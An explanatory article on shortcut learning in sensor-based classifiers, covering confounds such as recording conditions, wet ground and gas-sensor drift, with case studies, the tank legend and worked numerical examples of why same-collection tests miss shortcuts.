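# Shortcut learning from environmental confounds in sensor-based classifiers

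## How a classifier comes to rely on recording conditions

A sensor-based classifier is a program that sorts recordings into classes. The recordings may come from a microphone, vibration sensor, thermal camera, gas sensor or scalp electrodes, and the classes may be "worn bearing" and "healthy bearing", or "gas present" and "gas absent". Engineers usually collect recordings whose class they already know and use a training algorithm to find a rule that reproduces the known answers. Shortcut learning occurs when that rule separates the classes by something other than what the engineers wanted to detect.

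Every recording combines a target signal with the effects of recording conditions. The target signal is the part caused by the thing of interest, such as the rattle of a worn bearing. Recording conditions are everything else that shapes the recording, including weather, ground, site, device, time of day, and background noise. A condition that correlates with the class in the collected data but does not define it is an environmental confound. For example, hall noise is a confound if all the worn bearings ran in a noisy hall and all the healthy ones in a quiet hall. A classifier that responds to the noise will score well as long as worn bearings stay in the noisy hall. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a confound in this way and works only while the confound correlates with the label.

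### From recording to rule

McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning in Acoustics*, work through a small example that contains all the usual steps. Their data are 30,000 clips of sixty speakers saying the digits zero to nine in English, with each digit repeated fifty times per speaker. A raw clip has about 22,000 values for every second of sound, which makes it an awkward input for a simple classifier. So they cut each clip into overlapping windows of about a twentieth of a second and use a Fourier transform to measure how much energy each window holds at each frequency. The windows placed side by side form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. For every frequency they keep the mean and standard deviation over time, which turns each clip into 1,026 numbers. These numbers are the features the classifier uses to predict the label,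 which is the digit.

They then used 80% of the clips for training and the other 20% for testing. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, classified 93% of the test clips correctly. With features on a frequency scale closer to human hearing, it classified 99% correctly.

The same steps serve for very different sensors. In *Hearing the forest for the trees* (2026), the researchers take twelve ten-minute segments from each day-long seismic recording, keep the power at 100 frequencies, label each segment as forest or non-forest, and set aside a random fifth of the data for testing. (They add a control analysis within the classes.)

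For a neural network, training is a search. Write *x*ᵢ for the features of recording *i*, *y*ᵢ for its label and *h* for a candidate rule. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong *h*(*x*ᵢ) is, and the algorithm adjusts *h* to make the average loss over all *n* training recordings as small as it can:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The expression contains only features and labels, so it has no term to indicate that the engineers care about the bearing and not the hall.

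### Two features that both predict the label

A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of that omission. The researchers trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when position was no longer linked to class.

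At least three rules fit the training pictures. One uses shape, another uses position, and a third counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would use shape, probably without noticing the choice, but that preference comes from the person. Since all three rules fit, no algorithm could work out from the pictures and labels alone which one the researchers had in mind.

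Which rule a classifier learns depends on how readily training produces each one. The network's architecture and the loss function both affect this. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it could not have learned the position shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

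*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for one artificial case. The intended label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit alone helps predict it. The input also contains a simpler feature that matches the label in most examples, but not all. Earlier theory had shown that a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way can learn the two-bit rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. With the simpler feature present, that many examples are no longer enough.

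Simplicity only partly explains why a classifier relies on a shortcut, and for sensors it may not be the main reason. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that points to another reason. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the spurious part must carry further information about the label during training and none during deployment. The stars and moons example strictly falls outside this definition, because shape alone determines the label and position adds no information, yet the network still used position.

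In sensor recordings, the intended signal mostly does not settle the label on its own. The rattle of a worn bearing can be so faint that the recording looks just like one of a healthy bearing, and the noise of the hall then improves the guess. Even perfect training would reject a rule that ignored the hall, because that rule would have a higher average loss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) lists this among the reasons models learn shortcuts, because intended features are often noisier than unintended ones. It cites a case from sheet-metal manufacturing in which models that predicted product quality from sensor data relied more on production speed than on the forces on the metal.

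### How a condition becomes tied to a class

Recording one class after another is an easy way to create a confound. Gwern's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describing an example from his own project, which photographed 54 classes of insects. The insects arrived in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so they also differed between classes. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a form of feature attribution that marks the pixels behind a model's output, showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

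Sensor data also vary with the day of recording, in ways that are harder to see. *FactoryNet* (2026), a large dataset of industrial time series, includes a test of how well a classifier can identify the recording session from a robot's signals alone. For one robot, with five sessions of normal operation, the classifier reached 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. It still reached 95% after signal level, scale, duration and speed were removed, so normalising the recordings, a common precaution, would not have hidden the session. In the same dataset, the calendar day alone predicted whether a recording contained a fault with an AUROC of 0.937. (AUROC is the probability that a random faulty recording gets a higher score than a random normal one; guessing gives 0.5.) A fault detector could therefore do well on these data by recognising the day, though these figures don't establish whether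 any detector did so.

A classifier can also learn to rely on the site where the data were recorded. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

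Devices and their settings can correlate with classes unintentionally. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera metadata. Pictures about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players.

That last link differs from the insect bubbles in its origin, which matters when planning a collection. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation sampling-induced when the collection process produced it, and world-induced when it exists outside the dataset, as with waterbirds, which appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Better planning would have removed the bubbles, but a faithful sample of waterbirds would still show the correlation with water, and a larger one would only reproduce it more exactly.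 Weather can become correlated with the target in either way. A team may happen to record passing vehicles in a dry week and the empty road in a wet one, or the target may be more common in certain weather, as burst water pipes are in frost.

### Why the held-out test does not help

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as depending on one simple trick, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set. The split guards against memorisation, because a rule that has only stored the training recordings will fail on new ones.

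A same-collection test uses held-out recordings from the same sites, days and devices as the training data. If worn bearings are associated with the noisy hall in the collection, a random split preserves that association in both the training and test halves, and a classifier that responds to the hall gets the right answer in both. Enlarging the test set only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy while the association holds. Exposing the shortcut requires a shifted test, which uses recordings where the link between recording condition and class is different or absent.

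Stojnić and colleagues deliberately created a case in which the two kinds of test gave conflicting results. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and randomly assigned each class of object one of 22 compression settings, whose differences were mostly invisible to the eye. They then recompressed every training picture with either its class's setting or a random one, and varied the share that got their class's setting from none to all. As this share grew, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between class and compression. Accuracy on the original test pictures fell noticeably only when the link was strong. In those cases, someone who saw only the results from the same collection would have concluded that the model was improving.

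Crop disease diagnosis provides an example in which researchers did not deliberately link recording conditions to the labels. Some recent systems diagnose disease from a photograph of the plant and farm sensor readings, and their developers report that the readings raise accuracy. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, asked whether the readings describe the plant's surroundings or only identify when and where someone took the photograph. In one dataset, 5,767 images shared only 780 distinct series of greenhouse readings. In a published study's split of that dataset, 91.9% of the test images had exactly the same readings as at least one training image.

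Kang trained a classifier on the readings alone and scored it by macro-F1, an average over the classes with a maximum of 1. It scored 0.885 on a random split and 0.653 when all images with the same series had to stay on one side of the split. A split that keeps whole sites, days, sessions or devices together in this way is called a grouped split. Much of the higher score therefore came from recognising series that were also in the training data. A classifier given only the date and time did about as well under either split, so the remaining 0.653 cannot be taken as the contribution of the greenhouse climate. On the published study's own split, date and time alone matched the score that the study had reported for its full model, which also used photographs.

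Machine-learning researchers call a model's reliance on an unintended cue Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps reached the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Ordinary exhibitions would have kept succeeding because the questioner was always in view, so Pfungst had to change the conditions, using blinders, to expose the cue.

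### Shortcut, overfitting and changed physics

A classifier that performs poorly in use may have overfitted rather than learned a shortcut. An overfitted rule fits accidents of the individual training recordings, so it fails on held-out recordings from the same collection, and more recordings of the same kind will usually help. A shortcut passes that held-out test and fails only when the conditions change, and more recordings of the same kind will not usually fix it. Geirhos and colleagues describe the difference with nested sets of rules, in which many rules fit the training data, fewer also pass a same-collection test, and fewer still keep working when the conditions change.

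A physical change in the signal is harder to separate from the effect of a confound. Suppose the engineers trained the classifier on warm machines and installed it on cold ones. Cold oil is thicker, and a worn bearing running in it makes a different sound. The classifier would still lose accuracy even if it had relied only on the bearing. McCarthy and colleagues name noisy data and observations unlike any in the training set among the reasons a deployed model can deteriorate, and neither requires a confound.

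A drop in performance on a shifted test could therefore come from either cause. The pattern of errors can help distinguish them. If the classifier uses hall noise, it will label healthy bearings in the noisy hall as worn and worn bearings in the quiet hall as healthy. A target-removed test is more direct. It runs the classifier on stretches of recording in which no bearing is running. If the classifier still tells the two classes apart better than chance, the background alone contains a usable confound. Cold oil does not produce this result, because it affects the recording only through the bearing. The remedy for changed physics is to record the target under the new condition, while the remedy for a shortcut is to record each class under each condition. Rain can cause both problems at once, since it may coincide with one class by an accident of scheduling and also change how the ground carries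 vibration.

### The network that learned the weather

The most famous example of a shortcut concerns tanks, and it probably never happened. In the usual telling, the US Army wants a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it classifies the held-out photographs perfectly. It then does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs, because all the researchers' pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all their pictures of empty woods on sunny days.

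In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman tried to trace the tank story to its source. The earliest printed version he could find was in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend" and cite no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story nearly word for word in a book the same year, but without the word "legend". In both versions, the tanks stood in the sunshine.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many later versions of the story, which share few details. In the version told by artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, the photographs came from two rolls of film that had developed differently. In another, the tanks were there in the morning and gone after lunch, and the network relied on the angle of the shadows. In some versions, the network was meant to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. In some, it fails on ordinary held-out photographs, which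 would make the story about overfitting.

The closest thing to an eyewitness account comes from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. The discussion thread *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes his email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about a meeting in Los Angeles roughly half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin recalled standing up and saying that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, and suggesting that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say in the email that anyone had checked this.

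Gwern guesses that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built an early network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963 and published on it in 1964. They reported no failure in their paper. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army agency behind it to classify the final reports. A preliminary study for the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures, so the network may have had no brightness to learn from. The connection between this project and Fredkin's remark is conjecture, and the remark itself was recalled about fifty years later. The evidence supports Fredkin having asked a good question from the audience, but there is no documented network that failed in the way he suggested.

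Gwern concludes more broadly that biased datasets are a real problem, but a smaller one than the story suggests. Modern image networks usually start from training on a million or more photographs taken by many people with many cameras, and no single shortcut works across a thousand classes. This argument has some merit, but Stojnić and colleagues found that size alone doesn't protect a dataset. The larger edition of ImageNet has a stronger link between compression and class than the smaller one, and models trained on it were more sensitive to compression. The argument also applies poorly to sensors, because a typical collection of vibration or gas recordings has a handful of classes, a few sites and perhaps one device, so a single shortcut may be enough to separate the classes.

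## Wet ground as a cue in sound, vibration and thermal images

Wet ground is a likelier confound for most sensors than the sun or cloud in the tank story, because water changes the sound of a tyre, the vibration of a footstep and the temperature of soil, and it can stay in the ground for days after rain. There seems to be no published case of engineers finding that a classifier separated its classes by wetness, so the numerical example at the end of this section is hypothetical, based on effects that researchers have measured separately.

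The closest documented parallel concerns plant disease. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes a convolutional network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow wavelength bands at every pixel. The images showed small discs of sugar beet leaf on agar, a moist nutrient jelly. Some discs were healthy, and others came from plants inoculated with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. About half of the inoculated samples had visible spots.

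Using Grad-CAM, a saliency-mapping method, the researchers found that the network relied on large areas of the leaf for healthy samples but on the agar for inoculated ones, even where spots were clearly visible. They also found that the light reflected by the agar itself differed between the two classes.

The agar under the leaf indicated its class, and the network used that cue. The parallel with wet ground is imperfect, because a diseased leaf may alter the agar it lies on, whereas rain falls whether or not a target is present. Either way, the rule would be useless in a farmer's field, which has no agar.

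### What water changes

On a dry road, tyre noise depends mainly on speed, load, inflation pressure and driving torque. On a wet road, the tread also pushes water aside and throws some of it off as spray. This adds a hiss, mostly at high frequencies, to the sound of every passing car.

The vibration a footstep produces in a shoe depends on the ground's density and stiffness and on how quickly the ground damps the motion. Water changes all three in loose materials. In sand, a little water binds the grains together and makes the surface firmer, but a lot lets them slide. Moisture also affects vibration travelling through soil to a distant sensor, as with the field sensors in a later section.

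Water also changes how soil warms and cools. Dry soil holds air in its pores, and air conducts heat poorly and takes very little heat to warm. When water replaces the air, the soil conducts heat better, warms and cools more slowly, and loses heat from its surface by evaporation. In thermal images, water mostly weakens the signal of a buried object, whereas on the road it adds a sound that a classifier could use directly.

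### How well a model can detect wetness

Abdić, Fridman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio* that a small recurrent network could detect a wet road from sound. They fixed an inexpensive microphone behind the rear tyre of a Mercedes and drove three routes in and around Boston, each once during or just after rain and once when the road was completely dry. For each 30-millisecond slice of sound, they computed 54 features, mainly the energy in 26 frequency bands and its rise since the previous slice. They then kept the 20 features that were individually most informative about whether the road was wet or dry.

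They trained the network on one route and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by recognising a particular stretch of road. They scored it by unweighted average recall, the share of each class that the network gets right, averaged over the classes. The best network reached 93.2%, and the average over all the network settings they tried was 86.6%. A support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, reached 78.8% on the same 20 features.

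The errors help show which cues the network was using. On two of the three wet trips, many errors came at the start, before the road had wetted the tyres, and at the end, when the car entered a fairly dry car park. Abdić and colleagues plotted errors against speed for one route, and every error on its wet trip came below 2.9 miles per hour. Average recall at those low speeds, including when the car was stationary, was still 74.5%. They attribute this to the sound of passing vehicles.

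That last figure matters most for other classifiers, because the car's own tyres made little or no sound, yet the classifier could still tell the state of the road from the background more often than not. A microphone installed beside a road to detect something else, such as sirens, would record the same background. Some of it may have been rain falling on the car, since some of the wet recordings were made in the rain and the study does not separate rain from tyre noise. The errors at the start of the wet trips suggest that the tyres mattered more, because any rain would have been audible before the tyres became wet.

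Footsteps carry similar information. Shih, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *VibWalk*, attached two accelerometers and a microphone to a shoe. Five people walked for 100 seconds each on dry and wet versions of soil, rubber, sand, gravel, wood and carpet. With 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, a convolutional network reached an F1 score of 96.9% from the microphone and 90.1% from the accelerometers. (F1 is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and also raises few false alarms.)

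These scores are probably too high. Shih and colleagues do not state whether recordings from the same walker appeared in both the training and test sets. In their main experiment, with 31 people on 18 materials, holding out whole walkers lowered the F1 score from 92.9% to 85.9% for the microphone and from 81.2% to 70.6% for the accelerometers. The wet and dry versions of a surface also came from separate recordings, so any other difference between the recordings could have helped the network tell them apart.

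Data from a walking robot show how much such differences can help a classifier. In *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1*, Smitterberg and Chen (2026) logged the joint positions, foot forces and body motion of a four-legged robot on ten kinds of terrain, including concrete, ice and deep snow. They cut the 51 recordings into windows of about two seconds. When windows from the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets, a network identified the terrain 98.6% of the time. When they held out whole recordings for testing, its accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 23% for always choosing the most common terrain.

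Smitterberg and Chen did not isolate the cause of the drop. They point out that windows from one recording share a gait, a speed and a battery state, and that terrain was partly correlated with the day of collection. Their training windows also overlapped heavily, unlike those of Shih and colleagues, so the footstep scores are unlikely to be as inflated. Performance on deep snow and ice stayed relatively high on new recordings, at 76% and 65%, compared with 27% for concrete. Some effects of weather on the ground therefore seem to carry over between recordings, as they must for a shortcut based on them to pass an ordinary held-out test.

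The microphone on the shoe also recorded its surroundings. Shih and colleagues recorded 13 of their 18 materials in quiet buildings and the other five outdoors, where traffic was audible, so background noise was correlated with the type of ground. They later had five people repeat the walks on 13 materials while a loudspeaker played white noise. The microphone model's accuracy fell to 9.0%, while the accelerometer model's fell only from 70.6% to 62.0%. Loud noise also drowns out footsteps, so this does not prove that the microphone model relied on quiet rooms. A better test would be to play recorded traffic softly during the indoor walks. The footsteps would stay audible, and a model that used traffic as a cue would start to mistake carpet for asphalt.

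Radar can detect wetness too. In *Automotive Radar Range Spectrum-Based Road Surface Classification by Using Machine Learning*, the researchers used a random forest to separate wet from dry asphalt with a forward-looking car radar. They report a "generalization error" of 88.7%, but their discussion makes sense only if this figure is an accuracy. They suggest that the classifier's mistakes came from dry patches in the asphalt they had wetted.

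The road, footstep and radar models were meant to detect wetness, so none of them was using a shortcut. But their features were ordinary. Frequency-band energies like those Abdić and colleagues used are a standard input for classifiers of vehicles, machines and speech, and a classifier trained on them also receives information about the state of the road.

### Rain over buried objects

A thermal camera can find a buried object because the soil above it differs slightly in temperature from the soil around it. Bragdon, Truong and Clausen (2022), in *Environmentally Informed Buried Object Recognition*, describe how this contrast changes over a day. Near dawn, the object and the surrounding soil warm at different rates, and the object often becomes visible. By midday, the sun has brought them to about the same temperature and the contrast fades. After sunset, they lose heat at different rates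 and the object reappears.

Rain interrupts the cycle of heating and cooling that makes a buried object visible in thermal images. As water seeps into the ground, it evens out the temperatures of the object and the soil, and the object disappears from the image. A detector that fails after rain has therefore not necessarily learned a shortcut, because the image may no longer show the object.

Bragdon and colleagues, at a US Army research laboratory, tried to improve their classifier by giving it weather data as an input. A thermal camera photographed a bare plot in New Hampshire, about three metres square, every five minutes. The plot held four buried boxes of fertiliser, two plastic and two aluminium, with their tops 5 or 25 centimetres below the surface. An edge-detection program marked 271,673 patches in the images as possible objects, many of them false alarms, and a neural network then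 decided which patches contained an object.

With only the image patch as input, the network reached an AUROC of 0.901 on its training data but only 0.510, close to chance, on days held out for testing. Bragdon and colleagues then added soil moisture, air temperature, sunlight, humidity and air pressure at the time of each image as inputs, and the AUROC on the held-out days rose to 0.922.

This is physically plausible because the same warm patch may indicate different things before dawn and after sunset, and a network with sunlight among its inputs can classify it according to the time of day. The network also made more mistakes when the soil was wetter, which is consistent with masking by rain.

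However, the five readings could also have helped the network by indicating roughly whether an image was taken before or after the burial. To balance the classes, Bragdon and colleagues pooled images from before the burial (11 May to 11 July) with images from after it (11 July to 15 November). The earlier patches presumably all carry the label "no object". Temperature and sunlight differ between June and October, so the network could gain a good deal from the readings without getting any better at finding boxes.

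This possibility remains despite their split by day. They used 131 whole days for training and 55 for testing, but drew the days at random, so the test days are scattered among the training days and share their seasons. The network also made more errors when the air was near freezing. The seasonal explanation would fit this too, because freezing weather occurs in the autumn part of the data, where both labels are present and the season alone cannot determine the label.

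Bragdon and colleagues don't report Kang's two baselines, the readings alone and the date alone, which would help separate the explanations. In a dataset from 24 Korean farms, Kang found that a classifier using soil chemistry beat a constant guess by 25 percentage points across pooled sessions but by only 4.5 points within single sessions, so most of the readings' apparent value came from distinguishing sessions.

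The thermal data allow an even stricter version of that check. Every patch in an image has the same five readings, so the readings alone cannot rank one patch above another within that image. An AUROC calculated within single images taken after the burial would show whether the network can pick out the boxes. If it stayed near 0.92, the physical explanation would be right, but if it fell towards 0.5, most of the gain would have come from the date.

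### How wetness comes to go with a target

A classifier can use wetness as a cue only if wetness correlates with the class, and burying objects can create that correlation. For *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection* (2025), Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues flew a drone over a field where a demining group and its partners had placed about 143 inert mines and munitions a year earlier. By then rainwater had flooded several of the objects. If digging leaves hollows that collect water, a classifier trained on such a field could learn to detect puddles. It would then miss mines on well-drained ground and raise false alarms at water-filled ruts. Lekhak and colleagues did not train a classifier, so it is unknown whether this would happen on their field.

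On roads, the recording schedule could link wet ground to particular classes. In *MVD*, Ashhad, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) recorded 4,229 clips at four places around Delhi, on both wet and dry roads. The clips contain cars, trucks, motorcycles or no vehicle. Recording in both conditions protects against a shortcut only if each class has a similar mix of them. In describing the dataset, Ashhad and colleagues report the number of clips in each class but do not break it down by road condition, so a reader cannot tell whether trucks, for example, were mostly recorded on wet roads.

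Their classifier reached 92% in cross-validation and 90% on 100 new recordings from five smartphones at various urban locations. This is some evidence that it works across different microphones and places, but they do not mention whether any of those roads were wet.

The link between wet ground and a class can also be world-induced, like the one between waterbirds and water. Ashhad and colleagues also use IDMT-Traffic, a German dataset that contains recordings of 3,903 passing cars and 251 motorcycles on wet and dry roads. Many motorcyclists avoid riding in the rain, so motorcycles are probably rarer on wet roads. A classifier could then treat the hiss of tyres on a wet road as evidence against a motorcycle, which would help on average in Germany but cause errors when someone does ride in the rain.

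Some data collections vary the ground deliberately. *Assessing Signal Distortion in Seismic Sensor Security Systems* reports recordings of people, animals, motorbikes and cars on asphalt, mud, grass and soil. This design removes the correlation between surface and target if each kind of target crosses each surface equally often.

### A thousand recordings

Suppose a team collects 500 recordings with a target and 500 without. Of the recordings with a target, 450 are made on wet ground and 50 on dry ground. For those without, the numbers are reversed. A classifier that used only wetness would label 900 of the 1,000 recordings correctly. The other 100, the targets on dry ground and the non-targets on wet ground, are the minority groups.

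A target cue, such as the rhythm of footsteps, is also either present or absent in each recording. It indicates the correct class 80% of the time in both classes, on both wet and dry ground. This gives the following counts.

| Ground | Target cue | Targets | Non-targets | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Present | 360 | 10 | Target |
| Wet | Absent | 90 | 40 | Target |
| Dry | Present | 40 | 90 | Non-target |
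| Dry | Absent | 10 | 360 | Non-target |

When the ground is wet and the cue is absent, the two pieces of evidence disagree. There are 90 targets and 40 non-targets in that row, so the odds favour wetness by 9 to 4. The same odds come from Bayes' rule. Wet ground multiplies the odds of a target by 0.9/0.1, and an absent cue multiplies them by 0.2/0.8:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 9/4

On dry ground with the cue present, the ground is again the better guide, with odds of 9 to 4 against a target. The most accurate classifier for these data therefore uses only the ground and ignores the cue. It gets 900 of the 1,000 recordings right, compared with 800 for a classifier that uses only the cue, so an engineer choosing between the two by accuracy would choose the shortcut.

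The classifier gets every example in the minority groups wrong, and these account for all 100 of its errors. Its average accuracy is still 90% because those groups make up only a tenth of the data. Recall is also 90% for each class, since the classifier finds 450 of the 500 targets and correctly rejects 450 of the 500 non-targets. The unweighted average recall, which Abdić and colleagues used, is therefore 90% too. Seeing the failure requires splitting each class by the condition of the ground.

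Suppose the team then tests the classifier at a site where wetness is unrelated to the class, with 250 recordings for each of the four combinations of class and ground condition. The classifier gets the wet targets and dry non-targets right and the rest wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. If the original proportions are reversed, so that most targets are on dry ground, its accuracy falls to 10%. Classifying by the target cue alone would still be 80% accurate in both cases.

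The result depends on which cue is more reliable. Let *w* be the share of recordings in which wetness matches the class, and *a* the accuracy of the target cue. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of wetness are

[*w* / (1 − *w*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

These odds exceed one exactly when *w* is larger than *a*. With *w* at 90%, the best classifier switches to the target cue once that cue is more than 90% accurate. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the target cue. The best classifier then follows it in every row and scores 95% in all four groups, wherever the team uses it. At exactly 90%, the two rules fit the data equally well.

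Wetness can still cause missed targets when the target cue is better. With a cue that is right 95% of the time, a recording that contains the cue has a 99% chance of being a target if the ground is wet, but only a 68% chance if it is dry. Many detectors raise an alarm only when the estimated probability is high, to limit false alarms. If the operator sets the threshold at 90%, the detector misses every target on dry ground.

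The example also assumes that the classifier detects wetness perfectly, which real classifiers don't. Suppose it judges the ground correctly with probability *r*, whatever the class. Its judgement then matches the class with probability 0.9*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*). The shortcut is the better cue when this probability exceeds 80%, which requires *r* to be above 87.5%.

If both classes had the same error rate, the 93.2% reported by Abdić and colleagues would exceed this threshold. The wetness judgement would match the class in about 85% of recordings, still more often than the target cue. Their 74.5% for a slow or stationary car would fall short, since the match would be only about 70%, and the best classifier would follow the target cue. So a confound that is physically present in a recording may be too faint for the best classifier to follow it instead of the target cue, though a better microphone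 could change that.

The example also changes if rain masks the target cue, making it less reliable on wet ground. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 recordings, the cue is right 94% of the time on dry ground and 60% on wet. On dry ground, the best classifier now follows the cue and finds 47 of the 50 targets. On wet ground, the cue is too unreliable to outweigh the 450-to-50 majority of targets, so the classifier labels every recording a target. Its overall accuracy is 92%, but it misclassifies every non-target on wet ground.

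This classifier would be hard to diagnose because it works on dry ground for the right reason, and an engineer might blame its errors after rain, which are all false alarms, on the weak thermal signal. Recording non-targets on wet ground would distinguish the two causes. A weak signal alone would make the classifier uncertain there and sometimes wrong, while the shortcut makes it wrong every time.

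Such a check needs few recordings. If the team in the original example sets aside a random fifth of its data, the test set will contain about ten dry targets. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% on dry targets would miss all ten about once in ten million tries, so ten straight misses would rule out that accuracy. However, ten recordings are too few to distinguish 60% from 80%, and the team would need that precision to judge the training methods that protect minority groups.

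## Gas sensors that identify a gas by when it was recorded

A sensor can change over time, and its readings then depend on when they were recorded, even if the site and the weather stay the same. Metal-oxide gas sensors change a great deal. If a team records one gas in June and another in August, a classifier can tell the recordings apart by how the sensor changed between those months.

### How the sensor works and why it drifts

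The working part of the sensor is a thin film of metal oxide, most often tin dioxide, on a heater that typically keeps it between 200 and 500 °C. Oxygen from the air sticks to the hot surface and takes electrons from the film, which raises the film's electrical resistance. When a gas such as ethanol or carbon monoxide arrives, it reacts with that oxygen, the electrons return to the film and the resistance falls. Other gases, such as ozone, raise the resistance. One film responds to many gases, so a single sensor cannot identify which gas is present. An electronic nose combines several sensors with different films or temperatures, and a classifier learns the pattern of responses that each gas produces.

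A sensor's baseline is its resistance in clean air. Drift is a gradual change in the baseline, and in the response to a gas, even when the gas stays the same. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) describes several causes. Months of heat make the grains of the film grow, which leaves less surface for the gas to react with. Sulphur compounds and silicone vapours bind permanently to the surface. Water vapour competes with the gas for places on the film, so the baseline also moves with the humidity, from hour to hour and season to season. The heater cancels small changes in air temperature but not large ones. Each sensor in an array drifts at its own rate, so the pattern across the array changes too, and no single correction can restore it.

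Drift normally makes a classifier worse. The same review cites an array of 16 sensors whose accuracy fell from 95% to below 60% over 36 months. But in one standard benchmark, drift made classifiers look better than they were.

### Sixteen months in a wind tunnel

Alexander Vergara and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published that benchmark in 2013. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas sensor arrays in open sampling settings* (2013), the recordings run from December 2010 to April 2012. The team mounted 72 sensors on nine boards in a wind tunnel 2.5 metres long and released ten gases, including ammonia, methane and toluene. They tested each gas at six distances from the source, five heater voltages and three wind speeds, and repeated every combination 20 times, for a total of 18,000 recordings. Each recording has 20 seconds of clean air, three minutes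 of gas and another minute of clean air.

Some of the dataset's makers later described the procedure again in *Dataset from chemical gas sensor array in turbulent wind tunnel* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján et al., 2015), where they wrote that they chose the gas at random before each release. In a random order, drift would have affected all ten gases about equally.

In *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) checked the order of the recordings against the file names, which give the date and time of each. One colleague, Jordi Fonollosa, had helped to make the dataset. The team that made it had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. They had also worked through the distances, wind speeds and heater voltages in sequence.

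Dennler and colleagues next plotted the baseline resistance, averaged over the 20 seconds before each release, against the date. The baseline jumped between recording sessions and drifted within some of them. It varied most on the boards near the centre line of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated, which suggests that earlier exposure to gas caused part of the drift.

The gas was therefore correlated with the recording date, and the date with the baseline. To find out whether a classifier could identify the gas from the baseline alone, Dennler and colleagues ran what amounts to a target-removed test. They took the recordings from one board at one wind speed and one heater voltage, and cut them into 0.1-second windows. For each window, they trained a separate support vector machine on a random 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The first window ended almost 20 seconds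 before any gas entered the tunnel, yet the classifier for that window identified the gas correctly in 94.3% of the test recordings, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

Engineers commonly correct for drift by subtracting the first reading of each recording from the later ones. With this correction, accuracy in the first window fell to chance, because every sensor then started at zero. But by five seconds, still 15 seconds before the gas was released, accuracy was clearly above chance again. Subtraction removes the baseline's level but not its slope, and the slope also differed between batches.

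Dennler and colleagues suspect that some of this slope came from sensors still recovering from the previous release. If so, recording in batches made the problem worse, because the previous release in a batch was usually the same gas. During the clean air at the start of a toluene recording, the sensors may still have had a little toluene on them. That residue would be a chemical trace of the right gas, but it wouldn't help a detector exposed to a leak for the first time.

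They then looked for a part of the data with less drift. They kept methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara's team had recorded close together in time. They also switched to a board with a steadier baseline and left out the sensor that drifted most.

| Recordings | First reading subtracted? | Accuracy before release | Accuracy once gas reached the sensors | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gases | No | 94.3% in the first window | 100% | 10% |
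| Ten gases | Yes | At chance, then clearly above it from 5 seconds | Near 100% | 10% |
| Three gases | No | About 75% | Barely higher | 33.3% |
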